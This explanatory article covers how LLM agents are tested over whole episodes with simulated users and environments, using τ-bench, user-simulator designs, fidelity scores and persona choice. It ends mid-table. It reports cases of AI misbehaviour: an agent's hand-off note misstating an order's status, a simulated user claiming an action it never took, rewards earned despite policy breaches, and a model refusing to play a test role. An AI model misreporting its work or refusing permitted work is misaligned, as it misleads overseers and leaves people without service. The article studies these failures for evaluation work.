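# Testing LLM agents over whole trajectories with simulated users and environments

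## Why agents are tested over whole trajectories

A large language model (LLM) becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act over many steps by sending messages and calling tools, which are functions that, for example, look up an order, change a database or run a program. Evaluators test an agent by running it through a whole episode, from the first message to the last action, and scoring the result. Recruiting real customers is slow and expensive, and an untested agent could damage a live database, so the test usually replaces both. A second language model plays the customer (the simulated user), and a set of programs stands in for the systems the agent acts on (the environment). A trajectory is the full record of one episode, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and final state.

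*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test in which agents handle customers' requests at a mock online shop and a mock airline. Its original version is the simplest to analyze. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent gets 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. Later versions followed in June 2025 and March 2026, according to their co-author Barres. In the first of these, τ²-bench, the user can also call tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025).

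### One episode in the shop

In one of the shop's 115 scenarios, an invented customer named Yusuf Rossi has received an order of five items. He wants to exchange the mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and the smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky full-size keyboard with an RGB backlight, he will take one with no backlight. A scenario, which Yao and colleagues call a task, combines a goal like this with a starting state of the environment, rules for the agent and a test of success. Rossi's instruction also includes a short persona, which describes who the user is and how they behave. He is detail-oriented and wants everything handled in one go.

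Agent, user and scoring code each work from different information:

| | Agent | Simulated user | Scoring code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop policy and tool descriptions | yes | no | no |
| Rossi's goal and persona | only what he mentions | yes | no |
| Messages between the two | yes | yes | the agent's messages |
| Tool calls and their results | yes | no | no |
| Database | through tools only | no | final state |
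| Expected change to the database | no | no | yes |

The episode then runs as a loop.

1. The simulated user writes a message.
2. The agent takes one action, which is either a reply or a tool call.
3. After a tool call, a Python function reads or changes the database and returns a result, and the agent acts again. After a reply, the user's model receives the conversation so far and generates the next message. Each side's stretch of activity before the other speaks is a turn.
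4. The loop ends when the simulated user sends a stop marker, or when the agent has used up its 30 actions.

In Rossi's episode, GPT-4 played Rossi, and the agent, built on GPT-4o, took 14 actions. Rossi first asked about "a couple of exchanges" and declined to give an email address, so the agent found his account by name and postcode. He then described only the keyboard. The agent checked the order and the stock, offered two keyboards close to what he wanted, listed the details of the one he chose and asked him to confirm. After he confirmed, the agent called the exchange tool for the keyboard alone, which changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". Then Rossi brought up the thermostat. The agent found the right model, got his consent and called the tool again, but the call returned an error because the tool accepts only delivered orders. The agent passed the case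 to a human colleague with a note that incorrectly said the order's status was still "delivered".

The policy in the agent's prompt covered this case. The exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent has to collect all the items first and remind the customer to check that the list is complete.

The score does not depend on the route the conversation took. The code compares the final database with the one the expected change would produce, and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The reward is r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is the result of the database check, r_output is the result of the message check, and each is 0 or 1. Rossi's scenario requires no such facts, so the reward depends only on the database. His order lists one exchanged item where the expected database lists two, so the reward is 0.

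An exact comparison like this only works if each scenario has a single correct ending. To work towards this, Yao and colleagues drafted an instruction, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, read the trajectory, tightened the wording and repeated. They also ran every shop scenario at least 40 times and inspected those with little or no success. Faults remained in 24 of the 50 original airline scenarios, according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page. Yao and colleagues also point out that an agent can get a reward of 1 despite breaking the policy, for example by processing a return without asking the customer first.

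### What single replies leave out

If an evaluator had graded Rossi's agent one message at a time, the message just before the first exchange would have done well. In it, the agent names the right keyboard and the right prices, explains the refund and asks for an explicit yes. A strict grader checking it against the policy might notice the missing reminder, but could not tell whether the omission mattered, because it does no harm to a customer who only wants a keyboard. It mattered here because the environment did not allow a second exchange after the first, so no later reply could have completed the task.

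Other failures are omissions, with no bad message in the conversation. In another shop scenario, Mei Patel suspected she had mistyped her address. The agent looked up both of her open orders, and both had the wrong house number. It corrected her profile and the one order she had mentioned, and reported those two updates accurately, but it left the other order unchanged, so that parcel would go to the wrong house. Yao and colleagues read 36 failed shop episodes by hand and attributed 19% to compound requests that the agent only partly completed. Another 25% were wrong decisions like the one in Rossi's case, and about 55% were wrong tool arguments or wrong information.

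Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, explains that when an agent finishes by saying a flight is booked, the test should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

The test needs a user who can respond to whatever the agent does, so replaying recorded conversations would not work. If the agent had asked Rossi whether he wanted to exchange anything else, the next line of the old transcript would have been a reply to a different question.

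Early mistakes matter most because later steps build on them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong ID or a missing filter stays in the agent's working state, where later steps reuse it as if it were correct. In voice tests by Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, an agent that misheard a name or email address at the identity check failed at everything after it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to locate such faults in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using the language model Claude to annotate them. The median position of the original fault was 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom usually appeared much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Rossi's agent also failed to act on such evidence, since the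 result of its first exchange call contained the order's new status. The sample consists entirely of failures, though, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore such evidence and still succeed.

### Ten steps at 95%

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can never repair a mistake, it gets t steps right with probability pᵗ. At 95% accuracy per step, it would fail about four in ten episodes of ten steps (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and nearly two in three episodes of twenty steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that success falls to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With s = 0.5, that is 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 steps, roughly five times as many, at 99%.

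Real agents violate both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues tested independence with a deliberately easy task. They gave a model a dictionary of words and numbers, then one word per turn, and asked it to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, they rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they included, the worse the models did at turn 100. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history had no errors, so length alone also lowers accuracy. Earlier mistakes did not affect thinking models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so this effect may matter less for agents built on them.

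Steps also depend on each other in ordinary tool use. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared consecutive tool calls within the same trajectory and found that a call off the task's canonical path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too, against a baseline of 18.1%. A call off that path can still be a good one, so this is stronger evidence that steps are dependent than that errors accumulate.

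An agent that can repair its mistakes is more likely to get through a long run without failing. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. About 10% of all runs avoid failure for 100 steps if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about 60% if they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step. The probabilities are illustrative rather than measured, but the comparison makes it plausible that noticing and undoing mistakes matters a great deal in long runs. Recovery also depends on the environment. The mock shop has no tool for undoing an exchange, so even an agent that noticed its error could only have called in a human.

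More generally, the chance of getting through N steps without failure is the product of (1 − λₜ) over the steps, where λₜ is the chance of failing at step t after surviving the earlier ones. The simple formula keeps λ constant. In practice, λ depends on what has happened so far, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent compounding only as a useful null model. The survey points instead to a bimodal pattern in which runs either go fine or derail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. Wang and colleagues trace one bad run in which an agent that needed an answer from a coworker renamed its own chat account after that coworker, sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Multiplying step accuracies would not have predicted this failure, so evaluators have to run the episodes.

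### The quantity a test estimates

What evaluators want, then, is an average over episodes. Write x for a trajectory and R(x) for its outcome, meaning whatever they score about the whole of it: 1 for success and 0 for failure, say, or 1 if a harmful act occurs anywhere in the run. The target is the expected outcome in deployment,

V = E[R(x)],

where the average runs over the scenarios that come up, the users who bring them, the responses of the environment and the agent's own randomness. For a given scenario and user, the probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps,

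P(x) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · q(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

Here hₜ is the prefix, the part of the trajectory up to step t. The agent chooses action aₜ with probability π, based on what it has observed of that prefix. The response oₜ₊₁ has probability q and comes from the user after a message and from the environment after a tool call. Yao and colleagues similarly model τ-bench as a partially observable Markov decision process, whose hidden state consists of the database and the user. The agent can influence this state but only partly observe it.

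A simulation keeps π, the agent under test, and replaces the rest with the evaluator's choices. In the τ-bench shop the scenarios are 115 hand-checked ones with equal weight, the user is always GPT-4, and the environment is deterministic code. Call the expected outcome under those choices V_sim, and the average over the episodes actually run V̂. The error of the test then splits in two:

V̂ − V = (V̂ − V_sim) + (V_sim − V).

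Running more episodes reduces the sampling error in the measured success rate. With a success rate of 60% and 1,000 independent episodes, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The error from differences between the simulated world and the real one stays the same however many episodes the evaluator runs.

A precise score can still be a poor estimate of how an agent will perform in deployment. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, repeated its whole procedure three times for two models, with a fresh environment, user and agent each time. The success rates had standard deviations of only 1.2 and 0.7 points, but they measured performance with one particular simulated user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing only the model that played the customer raised the same agent's score on the τ-bench shop from 67.0% to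 75.9%. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) put 451 people in the customer's place and found that simulated users tend to inflate success.

The choice of scenarios also distorts the test. Requiring a single correct ending makes scoring easy but excludes the vague and half-decided requests that real customers make.

Rossi's episode also depended on the user. GPT-4, playing a man who wants everything handled in one go, mentioned the thermostat only after the keyboard exchange had gone through. The same agent would probably have had a much easier case if the customer had named both items in the first message. Rerunning the episode with GPT-4 as the user will not show how many of the shop's customers do that.

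## How a simulated user works

Researchers built simulated users long before language models, to train telephone systems that booked flights or found restaurants. These systems learned by trial and error how to run a conversation, and *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques for Reinforcement-Learning* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) explains that there were too few recorded dialogues for them to learn from. A typical collection held about a thousand annotated dialogues, while one group was working with some 10⁸⁷ possible dialogue states. A simulated user could supply as many conversations as the training needed, including ones unlike any that had been recorded.

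Most of these simulators exchanged dialogue acts, which are labels such as "give destination: New York", instead of sentences. A 1997 model chose the user's next act based only on the system's last act, using probabilities estimated from recordings. Because earlier turns had no effect, a simulated traveller could say he was flying from New York and, one question later, ask to go to New York. Later designs gave the user a fixed goal. One of them required developers to map out every path a conversation could take, which took a lot of manual work. Some branches depended on the goal and others on chance.

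*The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* (Schatzmann and Young, 2009) represents the user's state more compactly, as a goal and an agenda. The goal lists constraints, such as a central bar that serves beer, and requests, such as its address and phone number. The agenda is a stack of the dialogue acts still to come, with a goodbye at the bottom. The simulator forms each reply by taking acts off the top. When the system asks a question or gets a constraint wrong, the simulator adds new acts to the top, and any request that has to wait stays on the stack.

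When a language model plays the user, the developer describes the customer in ordinary prose and the model writes the messages. This requires no act labels or training dialogues. The wording varies between runs while the scenario stays the same, and Yao and colleagues use this variation to test whether an agent succeeds consistently. The drawback is that the user's goal is now just text in a prompt, so unless the developer adds something to track it, the model has to infer from the conversation at every turn what the user still wants.

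### The parts of the prompt

In the simplest design, one model generates each user message uₜ from a distribution

uₜ ~ U(· | G, vₜ),

where G is a private specification and vₜ is the part of the prefix that the user can see, which in the original τ-bench is only the messages. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, divide G into labelled fields and add general rules that are the same for every scenario. For Ivan Hernandez, a customer of the mock shop, the specification comes to roughly this:

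| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find out when an order will arrive. If it has not shipped, cancel the air purifier in it. If that is impossible, cancel the whole order, but only for a refund to a gift card. |
| Known facts | His name, user ID, city and postcode (92133) |
| Unknown facts | His email address, the order's shipping status, and whether the shop allows partial cancellations or gift card refunds |
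| Persona | Polite, brief and firm |
| Disclosure | Start with the delivery question. Mention each fallback only when the agent has ruled out the previous option. Give other information when the agent asks for it. |
| Honesty | Treat anything the scenario leaves out as unknown, and never make it up. |
| Stopping | Send a marker when the goal is met, when the agent hands the case to a colleague, or when the scenario gives too little information to continue. |

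Suppose Hernandez asks about his order, and the agent requests either his email address or his name and postcode. This reply would follow the specification: "I don't remember which email I used. I'm Ivan Hernandez, postcode 92133." This one would break it: "I'm Ivan Hernandez, 92133. The order hasn't shipped yet, so please cancel the air purifier, or the whole order if you can't do that, as long as the refund goes on a gift card."

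The faulty reply is fluent and sounds like a customer. But Hernandez has no way of knowing that the order hasn't shipped, and he volunteers his fallbacks, which the agent was supposed to discover by explaining what the shop could and couldn't do.

The model also decides when to stop. *User simulation*, the guide to a commercial simulator from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a model that returns its reasoning, its next message and a flag for whether it has reached its goal. The conversation also ends at a turn limit, ten by default, and an empty message counts as success. A badly timed stop can ruin an episode. In one τ²-bench shop conversation, the agent asked for a final confirmation before changing an order. The simulated user confirmed and sent the stop marker in the same message, so the episode ended before the agent could make the change.

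Errors like this were common in 2025. Barres and colleagues had two annotators check each conversation in a set where GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. They found user errors in 40% of the shop conversations and 47% of the airline ones. An error made the task impossible to complete in 12% of the shop conversations and 13% of the airline ones. In most of these critical errors, the simulated user stopped early or forgot a constraint.

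Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, sorted the failures of two small open models acting as simulated users. In a third of the failures, the simulator mixed up parts of its goal, for example by asking to return two items when it should have returned one and exchanged the other. In 23%, it contradicted its instructions, for example by making up a credit card number when the user didn't have the card to hand. In another 21%, the conversation stopped too early or ran on to the length limit. In the rest, the user ran out of turns or got stuck on one part of the goal. Across a wider group of small and large open models, failure rates ranged from 10% to 40%.

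A general-purpose assistant may also refuse to play the user. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains models specifically for this role, reports that Claude Opus 5 refused the role in a persuasion game. The agents got zero reward in those episodes, regardless of their ability.

### Keeping track of the goal

Some simulators keep an explicit record of progress, Sₜ, and update it before writing each message:

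Sₜ = Φ(Sₜ₋₁, G, vₜ), then uₜ ~ U(· | Sₜ, G, vₜ).

Mehri and colleagues use a checklist as Sₜ. After every turn, a language model marks each task as incomplete, attempted or complete, and each preference, persona trait or rule of conduct as followed or not. It marks a task as attempted when the user has done what they could but the agent or system could not complete it. Showing the simulator this checklist before each reply improved its success rate by up to 5.4%.

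A model that rewrites a checklist in free text can also garble it. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore brings back the agenda stack and lets the model change it only through four operations. PUSH puts a new need on top, POP removes one that the conversation has dealt with, MODIFY changes a pending one when the agent's message triggers a condition, and WAIT leaves the stack unchanged. A separate step then writes the user's message. In the Hernandez example, the model would PUSH a new need when the agent asked about his identity and could POP it once he answered. If the agent refused to cancel only the air purifier, the model would MODIFY that item into a request to cancel the whole order.

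Zheng and colleagues had a language model judge whether the simulated users stuck to the facts, followed their rules, made progress towards the goal and used the right format, and combined the four pass rates into one score. In the shop, the stack raised this score from 73.1% to 91.3% for a large Qwen3 model and from 50.3% to 72.5% for a small one. But on MultiWOZ, an older set of travel and restaurant dialogues that they adapted, three of the six models scored slightly lower with the stack than with a plain prompt.

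*Agentic Persona Control and Task State Tracking for Realistic User Simulation* (Karthikeyan, 2025) splits the simulated user into three cooperating models and tests them on 60 restaurant orders. One model tracks which items the restaurant's system has confirmed. Another chooses how the customer should behave next, for example whether to be casual or frustrated and whether to order everything at once or item by item. The third calls the other two and writes the customer's message.

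The three together raised the accuracy of the final order from 0.61 with a single prompted model to 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tracker accounts for all of this gain, because a version without the behaviour model did equally well. The behaviour model without the tracker produced a customer whose manner never changed. The full system took 23 seconds per reply instead of 5 and used more than twice as many tokens. The gain in order accuracy is better evidence than the doubling of Karthikeyan's composite quality measure, because a fifth of that measure is for traceable tool use, on which a single model scores zero by definition.

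### Users who act

A customer in the mock shop can only talk, but people who call technical support also have to do things, such as restarting a phone that the agent cannot touch. Barres and colleagues built a telecom test in which both the agent and the user can act. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, and the user has 30 for a mock phone. Formally, this turns τ-bench's partially observable Markov decision process into a decentralized one, in which two players act on the same state.

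In one scenario, John Smith's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he has any signal. The simulated user calls a status tool, and the result also reports an invalid SIM card, but Smith answers only what the agent asked. When the agent asks him to turn off airplane mode, he does, but he still has no signal. The agent then asks him to check and reinsert the SIM card, and the phone connects. The scoring code checks only whether the phone has service at the end.

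The simulated user's prompt has extra rules for using tools. The simulated user may call a tool only when the agent has asked for the action, must do one thing at a time, and must base what it reports on the tool's result. The agent never sees these tool calls, so it depends on what the user reports.

Barres and colleagues also tested the agent with no user, giving it all the tools and a written summary of the problem, to measure how much harder it is to guide somebody than to do the job alone. The success rate was lower in the shared version than in this one, by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Errors by the simulated user may explain some of the drop, since 6% of the telecom conversations the researchers checked contained a critical user error.

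That is still about half the rate in the shop and airline, and only 16% of telecom conversations had any user error. Barres and colleagues credit the tools, because a simulated user that can look up the phone's state is less likely to make it up. But they haven't tried adding user tools to the shop or the airline, so the rate may be lower because the telecom scenarios are easier to act out.

The agents in these tests handle requests, but many agents now produce documents, analyses and software. A simulated user who can't open those files has to rely on the agent's description of them. *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user access to the workspace. After each stretch of work, the simulator reads the agent's reply and the files it has permission to see. It can then comment, revise a draft or replace the input data, so that the agent has to redo an analysis it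 had treated as finished. A private profile specifies what the user could reasonably know and at which stages they might step in, but not their exact words. The simulator runs outside the agent's sandbox so that the agent cannot read the profile.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu et al., 2026) replays real sessions in which people had agents build things like web apps and games. The simulator receives the text of the files and summaries of tool errors, and is told to accept the work only if this evidence supports the agent's claims. A person would play the game, so a simulator working from files could miss faults that only show on the screen. The simulated user in *VISTA* (Lu, Shea et al., 2026) is closer to a person in this respect, because it can operate a graphical interface as well as call functions directly.

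### Measuring role adherence

A simulated user can improve while the agent does worse, so the agent's success rate is not a reliable measure of the simulator's quality. When Zheng and colleagues added the agenda stack to the large Qwen3 model in the airline test, the simulator's behaviour score rose from 75.1% to 87.0% and the agent's success rate fell from 47.2% to 42.4%. A user who reveals constraints early or invents convenient details can make the agent's job easier.

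*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) separately measures role adherence, meaning whether the simulated user follows its instructions. It uses 375 τ-bench tasks: 114 in telecom, 50 in airline, 114 in retail and 97 in a newer banking domain. GPT-5.5 was the agent in every run, and seven models each played the user once per task.

For every task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight pass-or-fail criteria from the user's private instructions and the general rules. Each criterion had to quote the passage it came from and concern only the user's behaviour. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the criteria, 2,141 of which remained in the final set. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the trajectories without knowing which model had played the user. The criteria cover four kinds of fault:

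- premature disclosure, when the user volunteers information before the agent asks for it
- goal deviation, such as stopping early or accepting an outcome the instructions rule out
- ungrounded statements, such as an invented fact or a claim to have pressed a button
- missed information, when the user withholds an answer or skips a requested action

An episode counts as faithful only if the user passes every criterion that applies. If cᵢ₁ to cᵢₘ are the criteria for episode i, the User Fidelity Score (UFS) over N episodes is

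UFS = (1/N) Σᵢ ∏ⱼ 1{cᵢⱼ passes}.

This is a strict standard. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so if the criteria are independent, a score of .845 corresponds to passing about 97% of individual criteria, and a score of .599 to about 91%.

| Simulated user | Agent's mean reward | UFS | UFS in telecom | User's cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | .796 | .864 | .711 | $0.056 |
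| Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | .778 | .474 | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | .779 | .612 | .254 | $0.025 |
| Gemma-31B | .737 | .845 | .781 | $0.018 |
| Gemma-26B | .720 | .759 | .588 | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | .720 | .752 | .737 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | .644 | .599 | .325 | $0.014 |

The same agent's mean reward ranged from .644 to .796 depending on which model simulated the user, a larger difference than Seshadri and colleagues found when they swapped simulators in the shop. In 24.4% of the successful episodes, the simulated user broke at least one of its instructions. The agent's reward doesn't reliably show which simulators do this. It was almost the same with Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B, even though their fidelity scores are 17 points apart, and Gemma-31B has the second-highest fidelity but only the fourth-highest reward.

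To see which faults affect the agent, Jain and Sandhu compared its pass rate with and without each kind of fault, within each combination of simulator and domain. Goal deviation lowered the pass rate by .515 on average. Premature disclosure was far more common, with 480 cases against 134, but it lowered the pass rate by only .043 on average, and its median effect was an increase of .033. These comparisons are between different tasks, and a confusing scenario could cause both the user and the agent to make mistakes. Goal deviation may therefore not have caused the whole drop, though the difference between the two faults is still very large.

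This happens because τ-bench's reward does not depend on how the conversation went. If Hernandez abandons his goal or hangs up early, the order ends up in the wrong state and the agent fails. If he announces his fallbacks in the first message, the correct final state is the same, but the agent has less to find out. Among successful episodes, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user disclosed too much, so it got full reward for an easier task. GPT-5.5 would presumably have asked for most of the missing information anyway, which may be why its pass rate barely changed. A weaker agent that tends not to ask could gain much more from a user who discloses too much, but Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent.

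The single fidelity score also combines different weaknesses. Without the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B moves from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B from fourth to last. In one telecom episode, Gemma-26B wrote that it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, so airplane mode stayed on. An evaluator testing whether an agent asks good questions should avoid Qwen3.6-35B. An evaluator who needs accurate reports of the phone's state should worry more about Gemma-26B.

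All seven models had their lowest fidelity in telecom, the domain where Barres and colleagues had found the fewest user errors. This is most likely because the two teams counted different things. Every telecom error Barres and colleagues recorded was a user stopping too early, whereas many of Jain and Sandhu's criteria concern how the user discloses information. One of their examples is a user who opens with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and his phone number. Tools can keep a simulated user truthful about the state of his phone without preventing him from volunteering information before he is asked.

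With one run per task, each mean reward has a standard error of about two percentage points. The 15-point range is therefore well beyond chance, but most differences between neighbours in the table are not. A bigger weakness is that the same model wrote and graded the criteria, so a misreading of the instructions could pass through both steps. For the human check, one author read ten tasks in full and 50 further criteria and judgements.

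Telecom allows a test without a language model as judge because the user's required actions are known in advance. The user missed one of these actions in 54 of 658 episodes, and the grader had passed every criterion in 23 of those 54. Counting the missed actions would lower the telecom scores by .009 to .070 and leave the ranking unchanged.

Jain and Sandhu also distinguish role adherence from realism. A simulated user who gives a name and number at the start of a support call breaks the τ²-bench rules, but many real callers probably do this.

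## Choosing scenarios and personas

Each simulated customer in the mock shop gets a single instruction that sets both a task and a personality. For example, Yusuf Rossi wants two exchanges and is detail-oriented, while Ivan Hernandez wants a cancellation and is polite, brief and firm. If an agent succeeds with Hernandez and fails with Rossi, the scores don't show whether Rossi's task or his personality made his case harder.

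To find out, an evaluator has to choose the scenario and the persona separately. The scenario fixes what the agent has to get done, and the persona fixes how the user behaves in the meantime. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, write the simulated user's prompt as

u = f(p, i),

where i is the task instruction, p is the persona and f is a template that adds general rules. They kept i fixed and swapped p between two reusable descriptions, an expert and a non-expert, with GPT-4.1 playing both. On easy airline tasks from τ²-bench, an agent built on Mistral Nemo completed 87% of the subgoals on average with the expert and 49% with the non-expert. GPT-4o completed 79% and 86%. Mistral Nemo was therefore ahead with experts and far behind with non-experts. Each task ran 20 times, but there were very few tasks. The pass rates move in steps of 0.2, as they would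 with five.

Changing a persona can easily change the task by accident. In *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026), goal achievement ranges from 51.2% with budget-conscious users to 67.0% with knowledgeable, compliant ones. But a tight budget limits which purchases are acceptable, so it is as much a part of the user's goal as of their manner.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer. Task completion fell by about a third for all nine models when a persona made the request in place of the original instruction. But the grader still scored the agents against the original instruction, and in 138 of the 343 losses on action tasks, the user asked the agent to stop and it correctly did.

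### Where scenarios come from

Writing scenarios by hand, as in the mock shop, gives the evaluator the most control but takes the most work. Reusing existing material can save some of that work. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents, uses 50 bugs from published benchmarks and 22 pairs of linked bugs from the histories of software projects. Each bug came with a known fix and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, so the scenarios had a test of success from the start.

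Production logs show what people actually asked for, but a transcript rarely includes the starting database or the correct final state, so testers have to reconstruct both. Logs also depend on how their owners filter them. One team with a year of customer conversations from a robotics company kept only those of 3 to 15 turns, because more than 20% of customers in that range left their contact details. Most of the shorter conversations were only greetings, and many of the longer ones were off topic. Scenarios drawn from the filtered set would miss customers who gave up after one bad answer.

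*Faithful Simulation of User–Agent–Environment Interactions for Scalable LLM Agent Evaluation* (Kudrinskii, Geng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's tools instead. Its program reads tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools, and builds a graph of how the tools relate. It then samples a path through the graph and turns that path into a multi-step task. In the mock shop, a path might go from finding a customer to reading an order to exchanging an item. The path also serves as a reference for judging the agent's tool calls.

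Each task can then run with different kinds of user, such as a Planner, an Improviser or a Goal-Shifter, and with a perfect, buggy or adversarial environment. The environment's reliability affected success the most, and the kind of user also had a strong effect. Agents that followed the reference path more closely tended to succeed more often, but the path did not fully determine the outcome.

Sampling from a graph can produce combinations of tools that nobody would have thought to write a scenario for. But it can also combine compatible tools that no customer would want to use together. The graph also doesn't show how often people make each request.

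### Scenarios from business knowledge

*SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues, 2025) generates scenarios in five steps from what a company already knows about its customers ("top-down") and its products ("bottom-up").

1. The company lists what its agent should be able to do. A language model turns each capability into a user goal, such as comparing two products, and the program works through all the goals.
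2. For each goal, a language model picks the relevant kinds of company material, such as the product catalogue or the list of frequently asked questions. A clustering algorithm finds the entries closest to the goal, and the program samples one, preferring entries it has not used yet.
3. A language model writes a customer profile to fit that entry. Some attributes are general, such as personality and demographics. Others come from the "ideal customer profile" that sales teams use, such as the customer's industry, budget and authority to buy. The model chooses all the values together so that, for example, the job fits the company.
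4. A template combines the goal, the entry and the profile into a prompt for the simulated user, who then talks to the agent.
5. A judge model scores each of the agent's replies from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness and faithfulness to the company's material. Another step merges the complaints about replies that scored below 2 into a list of unique bugs.

Shea and colleagues tested two agents, the robotics company's sales assistant and a shopping assistant with 13 tools. For each agent, they generated 150 conversations with the full method and 150 with each of two reduced versions. For the sales assistant, they also sampled 150 of the filtered customer conversations.

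| Users | Unique bugs, sales assistant | Unique bugs, shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAGE | 38.6 | 18.0 |
| Without ideal customer profiles | 29.0 | 14.4 |
| Without company material | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Real customers | 14.0 | not tested |

One conversation shows how both kinds of knowledge help. A simulated customer from a farming business asked whether a delivery robot was suitable for outdoor use, and later how long it took to charge. The assistant answered that the robot was designed for robust outdoor use and charged in three hours, but it is mainly for indoor use and takes five and a half hours to charge. The question about outdoor use came from the customer profile, and the question about charging came from the product material.

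Shea and colleagues report that SAGE finds 25% to 33% more bugs than existing methods, but they represent those methods with versions of SAGE that have parts removed. The comparison shows what the customer profiles add to SAGE and doesn't test it against a rival system. When three experts reviewed 50 low-scoring replies, about 73% of the bugs on the model's list matched theirs. The bug counts are averages over five repeats of the bug-finding step on the same 150 conversations, so their small standard deviations don't include how much the counts would vary with a new set of conversations.

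Testing with SAGE found 38.6 bugs, compared with 14.0 with real customers, which helps a developer who wants to fix the assistant. But the simulated customers ask more searching questions, so the bug count is a poor measure of how often real customers run into trouble. Shea and colleagues describe the attributes as a way to stress-test agents and don't aim to reproduce a real population. The model writes each profile to fit the catalogue entry, so the persona and the task change together, and SAGE can find a failure without showing which of the two caused it.

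### Traits that change the agent's path

A persona attribute is worth varying if it changes what the agent has to do. A vague user forces the agent to ask questions, and an impatient one may get angry if it asks too many. An expert is likely to give the right details in the first message, while a novice may not know which ones matter. An uncooperative user might argue with the policy or withhold a confirmation. Dialect matters if the agent misreads it. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to compare real and simulated customers.

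*AgentWorld* (2026) describes each simulated user by scores on the Big Five personality traits. Developers can add scores for other traits, such as 0.8 for tech-savviness and 0.2 for patience, and a program turns all the scores into a prompt. Very agreeable users can make the agent's job too easy and hide problems, so developers can make more of the users impatient.

Wu and colleagues chose attributes specific to bug reports. Their simulated developer describes the symptom clearly or vaguely, and offers no theory of the cause, a correct theory or a mistaken one. Suppose a program exports dates a day early because it converts the timezone twice. A clear user with the correct theory writes, "Exported dates are one day early. Timezone converted twice?" A vague user with a mistaken theory writes, "The export looks off. Timezone is fine, it is the template." Users with a mistaken theory come in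 two types, which sound the same at first. One drops the theory when the agent argues against it, and the other only when the agent produces evidence from a test, a reproduction of the bug or the code. Users therefore have no theory, a correct one, or one of the two types of mistaken theory, and combining these four options with a clear or vague symptom gives eight personas.

Wu and colleagues limit what the simulated user can reveal about each bug to a fixed pool of information, and use a persona to determine how the user phrases it. Real developers change their manner during a session, so the persona can change from turn to turn, with probabilities estimated from a coding assistant's logs. The whole sequence of personas is drawn before any agent runs, so every agent is tested with the same user.

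Traits can also affect the conversation without affecting the final score. *HAS-Bench* (2026) kept the tasks, the model, its permissions and the user's private information the same, and varied only how the user interacted. In coding tasks, the number of clarification questions the agent asked differed by 1.52 between kinds of user. An evaluator who recorded only task success could miss this difference.

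### The same tasks with difficult users

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) ran 157 scenarios from τ-bench with a cooperative user and four kinds of difficult user. One asks for extra services that the agent's tools don't support. Another drifts into small talk and complains if the agent ignores it. The third loses patience after failures and delays, and the fourth sends terse or half-finished messages. GPT-4.1 mini generated the users' messages.

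A difficult user might simply forget to mention part of the task, which would make the comparison unfair. Shim and colleagues therefore tracked which pieces of information the user had given and regenerated any conversation that left something out. Each scenario ran four times per condition, with these success rates:

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Small talk | Impatient | Half-finished messages |
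|---|---|---|---|---|---|
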